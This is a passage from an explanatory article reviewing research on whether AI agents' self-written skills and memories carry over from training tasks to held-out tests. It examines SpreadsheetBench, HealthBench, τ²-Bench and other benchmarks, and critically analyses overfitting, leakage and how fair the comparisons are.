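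Six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results. In 21 of them, the skill improved performance on the training tasks. Five of these kept the whole gain on the test, 13 kept part of it, and three kept none. Averaging the published scores shows how much survived:

| Benchmark | What was new in the test | Skills with a training gain | Average training gain (points) | Average test gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
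| SpreadsheetBench | Tasks | 6 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Code repositories | 6 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical specialties | 6 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Three others | Tasks or data | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| All | | 21 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

On average, a little over half of the training gain carried over to the held-out tests. Overfitting doesn't explain all of the loss, because counting only skills that improved in training favours those with lucky training scores, and that luck doesn't repeat on new tasks. Most of the test sets have 40 tasks or fewer, so a single task can move a skill from "kept part" to "kept all".

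The gain on SpreadsheetBench shrank by two thirds on the test tasks, even though they used the same kinds of operation as the training tasks, while nearly all of the gain on HealthBench carried over to new specialties. I would have expected the biggest loss where the test tasks were most different. The grading may be part of the reason. HealthBench gives partial credit for answers to clinicians' questions, so general habits such as checking sources could earn points in any specialty, whereas a spreadsheet task requires exact values in particular cells. Piao and colleagues don't think their six benchmarks can settle how much the difference between practice and test tasks matters.

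Ten of the 36 results fell below the score without a skill. Memento-Skills' much larger loss on GAIA, described earlier, came partly from comparing retried questions with first attempts. Here, both gains are measured against the same agent without a skill.

### From "when required" to "always"

The skills that transferred poorly often contained details of their training tasks, such as column names or an output file name. Others contained a fix for one failure, written as a rule for every task.

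Piao and colleagues show two edits from one run on RBioBench, their own benchmark of R programs for clinical and biological data. An early edit told the agent to check that all required files existed and that tables had the right numbers of rows and columns. It raised training success by 2.5 points and test success by 10. A later edit told the agent to "always" create summary files, for all tasks, where the previous instruction had said "when required". It raised training success by 5 points but lowered test success by 5.

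The second edit is an example of overfitting without leakage. It contains nothing about any test task, and its training gain would look like normal improvement on a progress chart. A search for copied answers would miss it because it is less specific than a stored file name. The effects are small, though, since five points is only two tasks on either set, and these two edits were chosen as illustrations.

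The researchers also asked whether a model could spot overfitting by reading the skills. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each final skill on questions such as whether it describes a reusable procedure and specifies when its rules apply. They then compared each pair of skills on the same benchmark, and the skill with the higher judge score also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs, or 86 percent. Ten of the other 18 pairs were tied on the test.

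The team's own method, which scored highest on every test and may also have suited the judge's questions, appears in 36 of these pairs. Even if the judge ranked all 36 correctly, it must have ranked at least 72 of the other 90 (80 percent) correctly, so the result doesn't depend on that method. The judge did its scoring after the runs had finished, so it did not influence them.

The judge predicted the effect of single edits poorly. Over 24 edits on RBioBench, the correlation between its predictions and the actual change in test success was about zero. On SpreadsheetBench it was 0.39 over 21 edits, which could still be chance. The judge predicted that both of the edits above would do harm and was wrong about the first. Noise must account for some of this, since one edit often changes the result on only a few tasks. For now, Piao and colleagues advise testing each edit by running it and using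 a judge only to rank finished skills, which takes little compute.

### Writing a new skill for each task

The proposed remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization (GSO), stops the agent from carrying task details forward. The agent keeps only a six-part guide to writing skills, which covers steps such as reading the task, choosing tools and checking the result.

1. For each new task, the model reads the guide, the instruction, the input files and the available tools, then writes a skill for that task alone.
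2. The agent attempts the task with this skill and checks its own output. It may retry once.
3. The harness throws the skill away.
4. During training, the model traces each failure to one part of the guide and rewrites that part. On benchmarks with pass/fail results, GSO keeps the edit only if it fixes more than twice as many validation tasks as it breaks.

A column name can appear in the skill for one spreadsheet without affecting the next. GSO had the best test score on all six benchmarks. It scored 60.0 percent on SpreadsheetBench, compared with 40.0 for the best earlier method, and 47.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 25.0. Its smallest lead was 4.3 points, on HealthBench.

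GSO has an advantage in the comparison besides a better memory. At test time, it makes an extra model call to write the skill, checks the output and may retry, while the other methods do none of this. The retry isn't leakage, because the agent decides whether to retry without seeing the test's grader. But it uses extra computation, and in the budget-matched study of web agents, a few extra steps helped more than any of the memories did. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show which part of GSO causes the gain.

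There is also reason to doubt that learning caused most of GSO's gain. On SWE-bench Verified, GSO gained 12.5 points on the training tasks and 30.0 on the test tasks. On SpreadsheetBench, the figures were 12.5 and 32.5. If the gain came mainly from improving the guide on the training tasks, we wouldn't expect it to be much larger on the test tasks, which weren't used to improve the guide. With 40 tasks in each set, some of the difference may be chance. Running GSO with its original, human-written guide would show how much the training added. Running the agent without a skill, but with the same check and retry, would show how much came from the extra attempt.

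### Sixteen failed tasks and 86 new ones

Some memories carry over well. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a system called Recuris on the 114 retail tasks in τ²-Bench. In each task, a simulated customer asks a shop's agent for something such as a return or an exchange, and the agent must follow the shop's rules and change the order in its database.

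The Recuris team divided the tasks before any learning began. A second agent read failed attempts from 16 tasks and proposed changes to the memory. Another 12 tasks were used to decide whether to accept each change, and the remaining 86 were used only for testing. Besides skills, Recuris's memory includes a list of the customer's unfinished requests, rules for when to show a skill, and checks that a request is complete.

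With the starting memory, which had no skills, the agent succeeded in 54.1 percent of attempts on the 86 tasks. The team ran the learning process three times and tested nine versions of the memory, with four attempts per task. These are some of the results:

| Memory | Gain on 86 held-out tasks (points) | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, last version | +11.9 | 4.7 to 18.9 |
| Run B, second round | +10.8 | 3.2 to 18.3 |
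| Run B, fourth round | +3.8 | −2.3 to 9.9 |
| Run C, second round | +17.4 | 10.5 to 24.4 |
| Run C, last version | +9.3 | 1.5 to 17.4 |

Eight of the nine versions gained between 9.0 and 17.4 points, with intervals that exclude zero. The exception, from the fourth round of Run B, had a fault that stopped the agent from using its skills on the held-out tasks, so it served as an accidental control. Its small gain is consistent with no effect. The 17.4-point gain is the best of nine results on the test tasks, and Run C lost almost half of it by the end. A gain of about 10 points is a safer estimate for someone planning to use this method.

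The improved memory could plausibly transfer because it helped the agent keep track of unfinished requests, which is useful for orders and customers it has never seen. Before learning, the agent often found out what a customer needed and got their agreement, but never made the change. With the improved memory, the share of required database changes that it made rose by almost the same amount as its success rate.

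Most of the benefit may have come from tracking unfinished requests rather than from skills in the usual sense. In a separate test on all 114 tasks, tracking raised success by 23.9 points without any skills, while skills alone added 2.0 points, which could be chance. Readers who know only that "memory" helped might copy the skills instead of the tracking.

The paper's headline retail result, a rise from 58.1 to 81.4 percent, also uses all 114 tasks, including the 28 that helped to build or select the memory. This is leakage if the result is used as a claim about new tasks, but it can't explain the whole difference from the held-out results. Even with a perfect score on those 28 tasks, the 71.5 percent that Run C's second round scored on the others would give only 78.5 percent overall. The headline result must come from a different memory or different test conditions, so it isn't directly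 comparable with the held-out results.

Yu and colleagues found no clear gain on the benchmark's airline tasks. They tested one memory on 25 unseen tasks and another on 29, where the agent already succeeded 73 and 81 percent of the time, respectively. Most of the failures worth fixing had gone into the learning and selection sets, so few were left in the test. On Terminal-Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, the process ran thirteen times and accepted no changes. Learning from failures seems to help only when the agent would otherwise fail in the same way on new tasks.

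It is also unclear how different the retail test tasks were from the training tasks. Like EvoAgentBench's split, the retail split separates individual tasks, so the test could include a return that differs from a training task only in the customer and the items. The results are good evidence that the memory helps with new requests at the same shop.

### Nearer and more distant tests

*SkillLearnBench* (2026) tests skills on near-duplicates of the tasks they were written for. A method writes one skill per task, and the agent then uses it on versions of the task with different data, numbers or wording but the same structure, so that the skill still applies. A high score shows that a skill works for more than one set of inputs, but not that it transfers to other kinds of task.

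In *EvoMemBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built memories in one environment, froze them and tested them in another. On tasks using tools for file management, vehicle control, share trading and travel booking, memory from one area helped fairly consistently in the others. Between types of household task in ALFWorld, the effect was less stable and more often neutral or negative. The team's explanation is that tool tasks involve similar decisions, such as checking the result of one call before choosing the next, while the household tasks differ more in what they require.

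That explanation fits the retail result, where the useful lesson was to finish what the customer had asked for. It also fits a test by Dong and colleagues, who applied memories built on mathematics problems to other problems. The memories gave small, inconsistent gains on competition mathematics and consistently lowered the score on physics questions. A loss like this comes from applying advice outside the area where it holds, not from leakage, and the memory may still work well on the problems it came from.

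### Skill libraries and plain context

An agent may not need to turn its experience into skills to benefit from it. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a skill library with a simpler memory that keeps earlier tasks and feedback in the prompt. The benchmark has 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered from easy to hard so that later tasks can reuse earlier skills. After each task, the agent sees the grader's feedback and may write or change skills.

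The comparison covered law, finance and healthcare with two models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Averaged across the six combinations of field and model, the agent earned 46.5 percent of the maximum reward when it started every task afresh, 56.9 percent with plain context and 56.8 percent with a skill library. Comparing the skill library only with starting afresh would credit the skills with a 10-point gain, but plain context produced about the same gain without any written skills.

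The results differed by type of task, which the averages don't show. The skill library did as well as plain context or better in all six comparisons on questions that needed an exact answer, but it did worse in five comparisons on open-ended answers graded against a list of criteria. Written skills may preserve a required format well but lose detail that matters in other tasks.

These scores were measured online with grader feedback, so they apply to an agent that someone corrects after every task. Some of the gain may come from learning how each grader wants its answers. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's success on exact-answer questions rose from 32 to 86 percent with both kinds of memory. A gain that large would be less surprising if the agent had learned the answer format rather than medicine, but the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Learning the format isn't leakage if users want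 the same format, but the scores would then overstate how much medicine the agent had learned.

*SkillEvoReg* (2026) adds a held-out version of this benchmark. The agent learns on the first 50 tasks in each field, then the researchers freeze its library and score the agent on the other 50. Their method restrains each new or revised skill before it enters the library. The resulting libraries were smaller than the unrestrained ones in all five fields and did about as well or better on the held-out tasks. Much of what an agent writes down while practising evidently doesn't help it later. Guan and colleagues saw something similar when they compared three models. GPT-4o, the weakest, wrote more skills than the others and reused them less often.
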